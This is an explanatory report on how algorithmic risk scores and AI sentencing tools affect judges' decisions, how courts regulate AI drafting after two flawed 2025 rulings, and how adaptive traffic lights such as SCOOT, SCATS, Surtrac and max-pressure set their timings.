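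The PSA raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places, but its effects on release were quite different. Dane County's judge was already more lenient than the tool, and the PSA moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, so the total hardly changed. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool, which recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases, and nearly all the changes were towards such release. Its rate rose from 18% to 24%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance with almost 5,000 defendants in each group. The lack of a hearing may also have given the score more influence in Utah, but the trial can't separate this from the effect of the judges' harsher starting point.

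"Release" here means only that the judge did not require cash. Some defendants counted as released stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold, and some who had to pay did so and went home.

It is harder to tell whether the PSA improved decisions, because nobody can see how defendants given cash bail would have behaved without having to post it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

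Random assignment lets researchers estimate how risk scores change the number of needless cash bail orders, even though they can't tell how many there are in total. Suppose judges see the scores for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for another. In the group with scores, 560 people are released on a signature and commit no offence, compared with 540 in the other group. Because the groups were formed at random, they should contain about the same number of people who would commit no offence if released. An estimated 20 fewer of these people therefore faced needless cash bail in the group with scores.

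In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA made no significant difference to how accurately the judge's decisions anticipated missed hearings, new offences or new violent offences. Decisions that moved towards the recommendation were apparently about as likely to become wrong as right. However, the trial was not large enough to rule out small effects. The margin of error for the overall rate of cash bail, for example, is about four percentage points either way.

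An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky, with no substantial change in racial differences. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the finding of no significant effect on errors holds across gender and race, so the hint about gender deserves little weight.

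### Sentencing in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Broward County

No comparable trial exists for sentencing, where the judge must also consider punishment and deterrence. Stevenson and Doleac compared felony sentences in Virginia before and after the state introduced its risk scores. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the scores' influence declined over time.

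Pennsylvania's judges seem to have barely used their risk assessment tool. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and some called it "useless". Pruss attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to how the system was set up. Counties had their own habits about when to order a pre-sentence report, the sentencing commission had weakened the tool after years of objections, and the results were presented unhelpfully. For most offenders, the sentencing form carries no notation, so judges have nothing to follow or reject. What judges say in interviews may differ from what they do, but the design of the form supports their account.

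The evidence from Broward County, Florida, is very different. In *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues used more than 10,000 court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS to model judges’ decisions about whether to include confinement in a sentence. After adoption, people with low scores were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before, and people with high scores were much more likely to be. Confinement fell overall for both black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because black defendants tended to have higher scores.

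### Why the results differ

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their review does not cover the Broward study, which appears to contradict it. The discrepancy may arise because the Broward study is a before-and-after comparison, in which other changes over the same period can look like effects of the tool. A new prosecutor, a crowded jail or a change in the mix of cases could have reduced confinement in Broward County even if COMPAS had no effect.

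Comparing high and low scorers can also make it look as if the scores changed judges' decisions when they didn't. Suppose two defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record, but only one has a steady job. A judge who hears about the job may be more lenient to that defendant, with or without a score. Records from before COMPAS don't distinguish the two, so researchers average them together. Under COMPAS, if the questionnaire captures something about their work, the defendant with the job gets a lower score than the other. Low scorers then appear to be confined less than defendants with the same recorded traits used to be, and high scorers more, even if no judge looked at the scores. How far this affects the Broward result depends on how much judges knew that was missing from the court records.

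Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review describes a 2019 analysis by Viljoen and colleagues that pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk tools reduced incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If a court had been locking up 50% of defendants, that ratio would bring the figure down to about 39%, which is not a small reduction, although the review calls it one. The finding still calls for caution because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

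Study design doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since Utah's trial was randomised and still found that the share released without cash bail rose by about a third, from 18% to 24%. Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as an effect. A tool can change who is detained without changing the overall detention rate, as happened to some extent in Dane County. Bahl and colleagues looked at low and high scorers separately, which makes such changes easier to see. They found that confinement moved in the direction of the scores, which agrees with the results from Virginia and both trials. The size of the change remains uncertain, and a randomised trial at sentencing would be the best way to measure it.

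### Do judges defer too much?

The field evidence mostly contradicts the *Harvard Law Review* comment's prediction that judges would find it hard to resist a number. Utah's judges had the PSA but still required cash bail or detention for 72% of the defendants it recommended releasing without cash. Dane County's judge agreed with the recommendation in about three-quarters of cases after seeing it and in 70% without seeing it, so the agreement is not a sign of deference.

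In Virginia, the influence of scores shrank as judges became familiar with them, whereas it should have grown if judges were gradually ceasing to think for themselves. Laboratory studies also show limited deference, though they tested members of the public instead of judges. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing the algorithm's advice.

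Averages can hide individual cases of deference. A judge with a long list of hearings might accept a score without thought one day and examine one carefully the next. And if the Broward estimates are roughly right, some courts give scores far more weight than Dane County's did. So the evidence shows that judges in the courts researchers have studied best do not generally defer to scores, but a judge might still do so in a particular defendant's case.

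### Do judges override badly?

The 2023 working-paper version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined whether 62 bail judges made better decisions than an algorithm when they overrode its advice. The court assigned cases at random, so each judge received a similar mix of defendants, and the researchers could use differences in how often judges released people to estimate how well their overrides worked. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

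The researchers then collected details from case reports that the algorithm did not use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the more successful judges were less likely to release defendants who faced aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misbehavior before trial. The more successful judges may have done better because the additional information they used was more relevant, but this explanation is tentative because the sample included so few judges.

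Judges may have little chance to learn from their decisions, because they don't routinely find out what happened to the people they released. In laboratory studies, members of the public predicted reoffending fairly well when researchers told them after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse without that feedback. Courts could at least send judges regular figures on what happened to the defendants they released against the tool's advice.

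An override at sentencing is harder to evaluate, because the judge may be trying to do something other than predict who will reoffend. In Virginia, judges tended to be more lenient towards young defendants than the algorithm recommended. This is a mistake if the aim is prediction, but a judge may be lenient because he or she thinks that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old.

This defence does not extend to race. Stevenson and Doleac accounted for other characteristics and found that black defendants still received longer sentences than the algorithm's advice would imply. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may be the cause. Some fact missing from the data could also contribute, but no legitimate aim of sentencing would justify a difference based on race itself. Judges' freedom to override the algorithm therefore allows both mercy for the young and possible prejudice,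 and removing that freedom would prevent both.

### If courts followed the algorithm

Several researchers have asked what would happen if judges had no discretion. The most influential simulation, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by Kleinberg and colleagues, used bail cases from New York City. The researchers trained a machine-learning model, made of many decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, to predict which defendants would break the terms of their release. They estimated that decisions based on the model could cut "crime", which here mainly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A court could not achieve both reductions in full.

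The potential gain comes from how judges rank defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the most dangerous cases. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, often releasing high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. The simulated policy could also reduce racial disparities.

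One objection is the selective labels problem. A judge may have jailed someone because of a threat or a visible gang tattoo that was not in the data. If so, the behavior of released people with the same recorded characteristics is a poor guide to how that person would have behaved if freed.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this by comparing lenient and strict judges. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one 80, with cases assigned at random. The algorithm then selects the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. That leaves 80 people, the same number as the strict judge released, and the researchers know what all of them did because the lenient judge had released them. If fewer of them missed court than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

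But this method can only jail more people. The headline figures come from re-sorting all defendants, which means releasing some whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to assume outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judges would not release. The gains held under the several assumptions they tested, which makes the result more credible, but those outcomes were still not observed.

The objection applies more strongly to Stevenson and Doleac's simulation for Virginia, because they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Under that assumption, always following the tool's advice on diversion would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning some low scorers, the true increase would be larger.

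Results also depend on which algorithm replaces the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if the PSA's recommendations had taken effect automatically in Dane County, the tool would have made more errors than the judge on missed hearings and violent offences. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse. These findings are compatible with New York's, because a model trained on a large city's own cases may well do better than its judges even if a nine-item points table with a cautious local policy may do worse than a judge who was already fairly lenient.

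The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. In his analysis, replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where such errors occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. The results of replacing all decisions were mixed and depended on how one weighed jailing against misconduct.

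Imai and colleagues point out that a judge needs to know what difference cash bail would make to a defendant's behaviour, which even a perfect forecast of what the defendant will do if released does not show. An ordinary risk score gives equally high ratings to defendants who would offend only if released without bail and those who would offend regardless, although bail prevents a crime only in the first group. It gives equally low ratings to defendants who would not offend either way and those who would offend only if the judge imposed bail, perhaps because they lost a job after a few weeks in jail. The judge therefore cannot use the score to identify the people whom bail would push into crime.

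## Software that recommends a sentence or drafts a judgment

Courts in China and Malaysia use software that proposes a punishment based on what judges gave in similar cases, whereas a risk score estimates what a defendant will do. In the United States, judges and their staff use language models to find precedents, summarise filings and sometimes draft rulings. A judge still issues the decision in all of these courts, and no country appears to let software pass a criminal sentence without a judge.

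### How past cases become a recommendation

A program that recommends a sentence needs the facts of the new case, records of old cases and a rule for deciding which old cases are similar. In Malaysia the judge types in the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of the drug. The program then recommends a sentencing range, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026). Some Chinese systems extract the facts from the case documents. The high court of Hainan province introduced one that picks out the key facts, analyses earlier decisions and drafts a judgment, as Yuan reported in *AI-assisted sentencing speeds up cases in judicial system* (2019).

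Suppose the records contain ten cases in which a first offender pleaded guilty to possessing a small amount of a certain drug, and the sentences were 6, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months. The program might recommend the median, 10 months, with a range of 8 to 12 months, which covers the middle half of the sentences.

The recommendation predicts what judges would do, so if the ten earlier judges were too harsh, it will be too harsh as well. It also depends heavily on which cases count as similar, since adding repeat offenders to the ten would raise the recommended range. In China, internal court authorities often decide this, according to the University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026).

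A system like this can also learn from its own recommendations. Suppose judges follow the recommendation and give exactly 10 months in each of the next ten cases, and the designers add those cases to the records. Every sentence in the middle half of the 20 is now 10 months, so the range has disappeared, although nobody decided that all such offenders deserve the same punishment.

### Malaysia: a recommendation the judge may ignore

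Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the Malaysian states on Borneo, began using a sentencing tool in February 2020. It covered drug possession and rape and was meant to achieve parity in sentencing, The Star reported in *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). The tool was based on records from 2014 to 2019. In the first case, a screen in the courtroom displayed a recommended sentence of nine months for an unemployed 26-year-old man, and the magistrate imposed nine months, according to The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders*.

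Courts in Peninsular Malaysia began adopting the tool in 2021, and in Kuala Lumpur it covered 20 types of crime. Its recommendations there were still based on sentences passed in Sabah and Sarawak. A Kuala Lumpur magistrate who followed them would be sentencing as courts in those two states had, which makes sense only if those courts had sentenced well.

Malaysia has no rules specific to AI in criminal cases, and has described the system to the United Nations as a "non-binding guideline for judges". A judge can depart from the recommendation without anyone's permission. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes three cases that show how this has worked.

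| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis* (2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | High Court reduced it without explanation |
| *Adrian Kheung* (2021) | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit | None reported |
| *Sukerdi* (2025) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | High Court upheld it |

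The magistrate in *Denis* imposed a higher sentence than the software recommended, in order to deter others. The defendant in *Sukerdi* had seven times as much of the drug but got the same recommendation. Other facts, such as the two men's criminal records, may explain this, but a defendant who sees only the final figure cannot check whether they do.

During the pilot, judges followed the tool in a third of cases, according to an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute that SoyaCincau described in *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022). In the rest, some judges gave lower sentences, while others gave higher ones because they thought the suggested sentence would not deter offenders. The judges were clearly not deferring to the tool, but it can't do much to make sentences more consistent when most decisions depart from it, some upward and some downward.

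Defendants may find a recommended sentence harder to challenge. A defence lawyer in Sabah who appealed against a sentence that matched the software's recommendation said that many other lawyers would not do so, according to BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022). The Bar Council, which represents the country's lawyers, complained that it had received no guidelines and no chance to comment before the tool was introduced in Kuala Lumpur.

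### China: software that watches the judge

In 2018 China's Supreme People's Court introduced a national system that compares court decisions and lists similar ones, along with factors such as a confession. Local courts built their own tools. An overview by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice includes a sentencing predictor called Xiao Baogong, or "Little Lord Bao", named after an eleventh-century official famous for his fairness.

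Chinese judges are much less free to ignore the software than Malaysian ones. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts had tried to develop an "abnormal judgment warning". If a judgment differed significantly from those in similar cases, the system would alert the judge's superiors, who could investigate. Courts used it mainly to monitor criminal sentences.

More recent fieldwork by a researcher writing for the University of Cologne found that judges must search for similar cases before they rule. Some systems flag draft judgments that depart from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and a few propose a "correction". A judge who wants to keep the unusual result must justify it. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

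In both countries a judge is supposed to control the software, but in China the software also monitors the judge. Judges there have to explain a sentence only when it departs from the software's recommendation. Requiring an explanation for an unusual sentence is reasonable in itself, and an appeal court might ask for one too. But following the recommendation takes no effort and attracts no attention, so a judge with a heavy caseload has a reason to follow it even when the case is unusual.

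The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) describes fieldwork in China, which suggests that AI recommendations make sentencing more consistent, but also that prosecutors who see the recommended figure first find it very hard to move away from it. Chinese courts generally adopt the prosecutor's proposed sentence when a defendant has pleaded guilty, so a figure that influences the prosecutor may become the sentence even if the judge never sees the software. The fieldwork also found that responsibility had become blurred, because the prosecutor, judge and developer could each blame one of the others for a mistake.

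### Language models in judges' offices

American judges mostly use AI for the work around a decision rather than for the decision itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), the best survey so far, reports replies from 112 of the 502 randomly selected federal judges contacted in December 2025. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The most popular tools were those built into Westlaw, a legal database, which 38% had used, followed by ChatGPT at 29%.

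The survey also asked what judges used AI for.

| Task | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in a case, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in a case | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in a case, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Two of the 110 federal judges who answered this question, or 1.8%, reported using AI to make decisions, though the survey did not ask what kind.

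These figures are rough. Fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to reply than others. Fifteen judges who reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly, also ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Judges may know even less about their staff's use of AI. They reported that 40% of their offices used it for legal research, but several did not know whether their staff used it. One judge described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had AI write a memo on a question she had just researched herself. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the memo did not exist.

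State courts, which handle most American criminal cases, seem to have been slower to start using generative AI. In a 2025 survey of 443 state and local judges and court staff, 17% said their court used it, according to LawSites' *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025). This figure isn't directly comparable with the federal one, because it covers use by courts rather than by individuals.

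Some judges have gone much further. For *Judicial use of generative AI*, the National Center for State Courts interviewed 13 judges in late 2025, all early adopters. They found AI most useful for administrative work and speeches, but some also had it summarise long filings or draft written work, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. In March 2026 Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, Bloomberg Law reported in *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

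### Two rulings withdrawn in 2025

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after AI had introduced errors into them. Both rulings were in civil cases, but the office procedures that failed are much the same as those used to prepare criminal judgments.

On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote in a letter that the judge's opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of other cases. Neals (2025) explained that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, which his office banned, without telling anyone.

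In an order of 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. A law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI search tool. The order misquoted the state law and named people who had no part in the case. Wingate (2025) attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight".

Both offices required every draft to go through several rounds of review, including a check of each citation, but neither of these drafts did. In each case someone put an early version on the court's public record under the judge's name, and neither judge explained how that could happen. The lawyers on the losing side found the errors afterwards. Wingate replaced his order after three days, while Neals's opinion had stood for three weeks when the defence wrote to him. The outcomes apparently did not depend on the errors. Neals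 issued a corrected opinion in August that again refused to dismiss the case, as Law360 reported in *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, and Wingate maintained that his core reasoning was unaffected.

A trading firm's pre-trade control blocks an order that breaks a limit, but these judges' offices relied on people to remember the review, and nothing stopped a draft that had skipped it. Neals has since put his ban on AI in writing, which seems a weak remedy because the intern had already broken the spoken ban. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and has staff attach a printout of each case it cites. The printouts are the better safeguard because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so they work whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

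Grassley rejected the explanation that junior staff were to blame. He argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that "the buck stops with" judges because their names go on their orders.

### The victim video in *State v. Horcasitas*

AI can also affect a sentence without recommending or drafting anything. An Arizona jury convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for fatally shooting Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother addressed the court and expressed forgiveness. Wales had written the words herself, and she told Gault (2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*) that she wanted them to sway the judge.

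Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine, then imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available. Prosecutors had asked for nine years, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). The ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* cites a report that the sentence exceeded the prosecutors' request by one year, which would put the request at 9.5 years.

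On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence (*State v. Horcasitas*, No. 1 CA-CR 25-0191). Because Horcasitas had not objected to the video at the hearing, he had to show fundamental error, a demanding standard, and the court found that he had. Arizona's Supreme Court had earlier tolerated photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, but those showed something that had happened, whereas the video presented what the sister imagined her brother would say as if he were saying it. The video disclosed at the start that AI had recreated him, but the court held that "no disclaimer could cure that error". The court allowed the genuine footage of Pelkey in the same video.

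The software in this case supplied only a face and a voice for the video. A relative wrote the script, and a judge chose the sentence. The defence did not object to the video and the judge had no doubts about it, so nobody in the courtroom stopped it from influencing him. The appeal court corrected this nearly 17 months after Horcasitas filed his appeal.

It also came only because Lang had praised the video aloud. If he had been just as moved but kept quiet, the appeal court would have had far less to go on. The appeal judges admitted they could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, and the direction of the effect is puzzling, because a plea for forgiveness would normally favour a shorter term. In *Loomis*, the sentence survived partly because the judge said the risk score had made no difference.

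Lang himself is due to pass the new sentence. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same words in her own voice. This would remove the false impression that her brother is speaking, but Lang will still remember the video.

### The limits courts have set themselves

Courts that have written rules on AI generally insist that a judge make the decision. The rules differ in how much the software may do before then and in whether they are binding.

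The US federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's faulty order. It cautions against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that users independently verify all AI output and states that they remain accountable, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). It also recommends that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but does not require disclosure. The guidance consists of suggestions, and each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, as Law360 noted in *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 20% of judges formally banned their staff from using AI, a third permitted it and 24% had no official policy.

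China's Supreme People's Court set a firmer limit in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), under which AI may assist judges but never replace them, however far the technology advances. The court restated this rule in March 2026, and Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) presents it as a red line. According to IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the court has since told lawyers and litigants that if they use AI, they must check the laws and cases they cite, disclose that they used it and take responsibility for the result. The ban on replacing judges does not address deviation alerts, which put subtler pressure on judges while formally leaving the decision to them.

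In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a stricter policy for the state's trial courts in July 2025. It prohibits judges from using AI to reach findings or decide orders and judgments, and it requires courts to record each use of an AI tool. Such a record would have helped in New Jersey, where the judge learned of the intern's use of ChatGPT only after the opinion was public. However, the record still depends on people reporting their use of AI.

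South Korea seems more open to AI in criminal cases. A December 2025 roadmap lists sentencing and the assessment of reoffending among the tasks for AI, but these are only plans. Under the EU's AI Act, software that helps judges research or apply the law counts as high-risk.

### Consistency, backlogs and a judge's own reasons

Supporters of sentencing software want people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances to get the same sentence, whichever judge they face. A program can compare judges' sentences across thousands of cases, which judges can't easily do themselves. This is a good argument for showing judges what others have done, but a weaker one for following the program's recommendation, because past sentences may be consistent but wrong, and the program often has no field for the facts that make a case unusual.

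The other main argument is that the software saves time. Shenzhen, a Chinese city of 17 million people, has 1,173 judges for more than 700,000 cases a year, or about 600 each. In 2023 its courts introduced an AI system that cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). If each case needed one such document, a judge would save roughly 550 hours a year. Defendants would benefit too, particularly those waiting in jail. But the judge would save little if checking the draft took most of the hour, and the American rulings show what can happen when nobody checks.

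The most serious objection is that a court owes the defendant its own reasons. Simon Chesterman, a senior director at the government programme AI Singapore, argued in BusinessLIVE's report that a court's legitimacy depends on how it reaches decisions as well as on their accuracy, and that a judge "should not outsource discretion to an opaque algorithm". A defendant who knows why the judge chose 12 months can also dispute those reasons on appeal. If a program suggested the number and a language model then wrote a plausible justification, the appeal court would be reviewing an explanation that played no part in the decision.

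Judges sometimes fall short of this standard even without AI. The High Court in *Denis* gave no explanation for reducing the sentence, and judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted. A clerk's draft can still express the judge's own reasons if the judge has settled the outcome and reads the text critically, and the same could be true of a language model's draft. But a judge can ask a clerk why a case is relevant and expect the clerk to have read it, whereas a language model may generate an argument for the relevance of a case that does not exist.

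Drafting help is easier to justify after the judge has decided than before. Where software recommends sentences, a court could require judges to record a provisional sentence before seeing the program's recommendation. The judge could still change it, for example after learning that most similar offenders had received half as much. The recommendation could not anchor the provisional sentence, and comparing that sentence with the final one would show how far the software had changed the outcome.

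## How adaptive traffic lights set their own timings

Adaptive traffic lights change their timings without anyone's approval, but people choose what the computer should aim for and how far it may go.

### Cycle, green share and offset

The cycle is the time the lights take to serve every direction once. The green share, or split, is the part of the cycle that is green for each direction. The offset is the delay between green starting at one junction and starting at the next.

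When the green light switches from one street to another, hardly anyone moves for a few seconds, because the junction has to clear and the drivers at the front have to react. With two changes per cycle and five seconds lost at each, a 50-second cycle loses 20% of its time and a 100-second cycle loses 10%. But a longer cycle means longer reds, so drivers at a quiet junction wait longer than necessary.

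In 1958 the British researcher F. V. Webster published a formula for the cycle length that keeps average delay close to its minimum:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

C is the cycle in seconds, L is the time lost per cycle, and Y measures how busy the junction is. To find Y, an engineer takes the busiest lane on each street, divides the traffic arriving in it by the traffic it could release on a constant green, and adds the results. Suppose each of these lanes can release 1,800 cars an hour. If 720 an hour arrive on the main road and 360 on the side street, the ratios are 0.4 and 0.2, so Y is 0.6. With 10 seconds lost per cycle, C = (1.5 × 10 + 5) / (1 − 0.6) = 50 seconds.

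That leaves 40 seconds of green. Dividing them in the same two-to-one ratio gives the main road about 27 seconds and the side street 13. On average, ten cars arrive on the main road each cycle, and at two seconds per car they need 20 seconds to get through. The other seven seconds are slack for cycles when more than ten arrive.

If traffic grew by a third, Y would be 0.8 and the cycle would double to 100 seconds. If Y reached 0.9, the cycle would be 200 seconds. No timing can prevent the queues from growing once more cars arrive than the junction can release.

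The offset matters when junctions are close together, and somebody has to choose which direction of traffic it favours. Suppose the next junction is 300 metres along the main road and cars travel at 15 metres per second. An offset of 20 seconds gives them a green as they arrive. Cars going the other way that leave the second junction when it turns green reach the first one 40 seconds into its cycle. Its 27-second green is over by then, so they wait 10 seconds.

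### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive signals

A fixed-time signal follows preset plans, usually different ones for rush hour and midday. Engineers base these plans on past traffic counts, so the plans go out of date. In Bangkok, staff had to travel to a junction to change its settings, according to Kurrant's *Bangkok Scales AI-Powered Traffic Signals After Cutting Travel Times Up to 41%* (2026).

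A vehicle-actuated signal responds to detectors at its own junction. For example, a green might last at least seven seconds, and each arriving car might extend it by three seconds, up to a limit of 40 seconds. If no car arrives for three seconds and someone is waiting on the other street, the green ends. The rules stay the same all day, and the signal does not compare alternative timings.

An adaptive signal recalculates its timings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) describes the widely used systems SCOOT and SCATS as adjusting cycles, splits and offsets across whole networks.

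### One adjustment, step by step

SCOOT, the program London uses, dates from the early 1980s. It sets timings to minimise a "performance index", typically the average queue length plus the number of stops, according to *Road Network Operations*, a guide from PIARC, the world road association.

Detectors count cars well before they reach the junction. A program uses these counts and the usual driving time to predict when the cars will arrive. It combines this prediction with the times when the light will be green to estimate how long the queue will be. It then compares possible timings and sends the best one to the controller, the roadside box that switches the lamps.

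Suppose the main road's green is about to end, five cars are waiting on the side street, and the program predicts that two more cars will reach the main road's stop line three seconds too late. If the light changes on time, those two cars wait about 25 seconds each, or 50 seconds in total. Delaying the change by four seconds lets them through but makes each of the five cars on the side street wait four seconds longer, or 20 seconds in total, so the program delays the change. With 15 cars on the side street, the delay would add 60 seconds of waiting to save 50, so the light would change on time. This example leaves out stops, which SCOOT also counts.

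SCOOT can adjust the split at every signal change, the offset once per cycle and the cycle length every few minutes. The US National Academies explain that SCOOT searches only among timings close to the current ones, because large swings would disrupt traffic. As a result, the program needs several cycles to lengthen a green light substantially after a sudden surge.

### SCATS and Surtrac

SCATS, developed in Sydney, measures how fully traffic uses each green. It adjusts the timings, typically once per cycle, to keep that figure roughly equal across competing approaches to a junction. Like SCOOT, it depends on central computers that collect data from many junctions and send back new settings, so a central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area.

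Surtrac, a system developed at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, puts a computer at each junction. Simek (2022) describes how it works in *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*. Cameras detect approaching vehicles, and the program treats cars travelling close together as one group. It compares schedules for letting the groups through, revises its choice every second and sends neighbouring junctions a count of the cars heading their way.

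After Pittsburgh installed Surtrac at nine junctions in 2012, travel time fell by 26% and time spent idling at red lights by 40%. But pedestrians and cyclists noticed they were waiting longer. The cameras had been set up to watch vehicles, and the system does not count the waiting time of people it does not detect. The developers have since worked on including data from pedestrians' phones and electric bikes.

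### Max-pressure

Max-pressure is a rule that each junction can apply without a central computer or a forecast. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1992 method for sending data through radio networks, which researchers adapted to traffic about 20 years later. For each direction, the controller subtracts the number of cars queuing on the road ahead from the number waiting at the junction. The direction with the largest difference, or "pressure", gets the green light.

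Suppose direction A has 12 cars waiting at the light and 10 queued on the road ahead, while direction B has 7 waiting and 1 ahead. Subtracting the cars ahead from the cars waiting gives a pressure of 2 for A and 6 for B. B gets the green although A has the longer queue, because most of A's cars would only have joined the back of another queue.

If A's cars can take different roads, the rule uses the average queue on those roads, weighted by the share of cars taking each. If half go straight on towards a queue of 16 and half turn towards a queue of 4, the average is 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 10. The full rule also multiplies each pressure by the rate at which that direction can release cars. Here A would get the green light only if it could release cars more than three times as fast as B.

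Suppose four of B's cars get through and no others arrive. B then has 3 cars waiting and 5 ahead, a pressure of −2, so A gets the next green.

Max-pressure is proven to keep queues from growing forever whenever any method of controlling the lights could, without knowing how much traffic to expect. The proof uses the sum of the squares of all the queue lengths. Moving one car forward from A lowers this sum by 2, because 12² + 10² = 244 becomes 11² + 11² = 242. Moving one forward from B lowers it by 10, because 7² + 1² = 50 becomes 6² + 2² = 40. Serving the highest pressure reduces the sum fastest, and when queues are long, the reduction outweighs what new arrivals add.

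However, the proof assumes that every turning movement has its own queue, that the share of drivers making each turn stays constant and that queues take up no space. Real queues can block the junction behind them. The basic rule can also leave a single car on a side street waiting a very long time, because a queue of one creates little pressure. Some later versions use waiting time instead of the number of cars, and others serve every direction in a fixed order with a minimum green time.

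Few cities have tried max-pressure on real streets. At a junction in Jerusalem, it cut travel time by about 4% compared with fixed-time control. A related method at seven junctions in India and Indonesia reduced delay on some approaches by 12% to 30% at most, also compared with fixed-time control. However, it lacked the central feature of max-pressure, which is accounting for the queues ahead.

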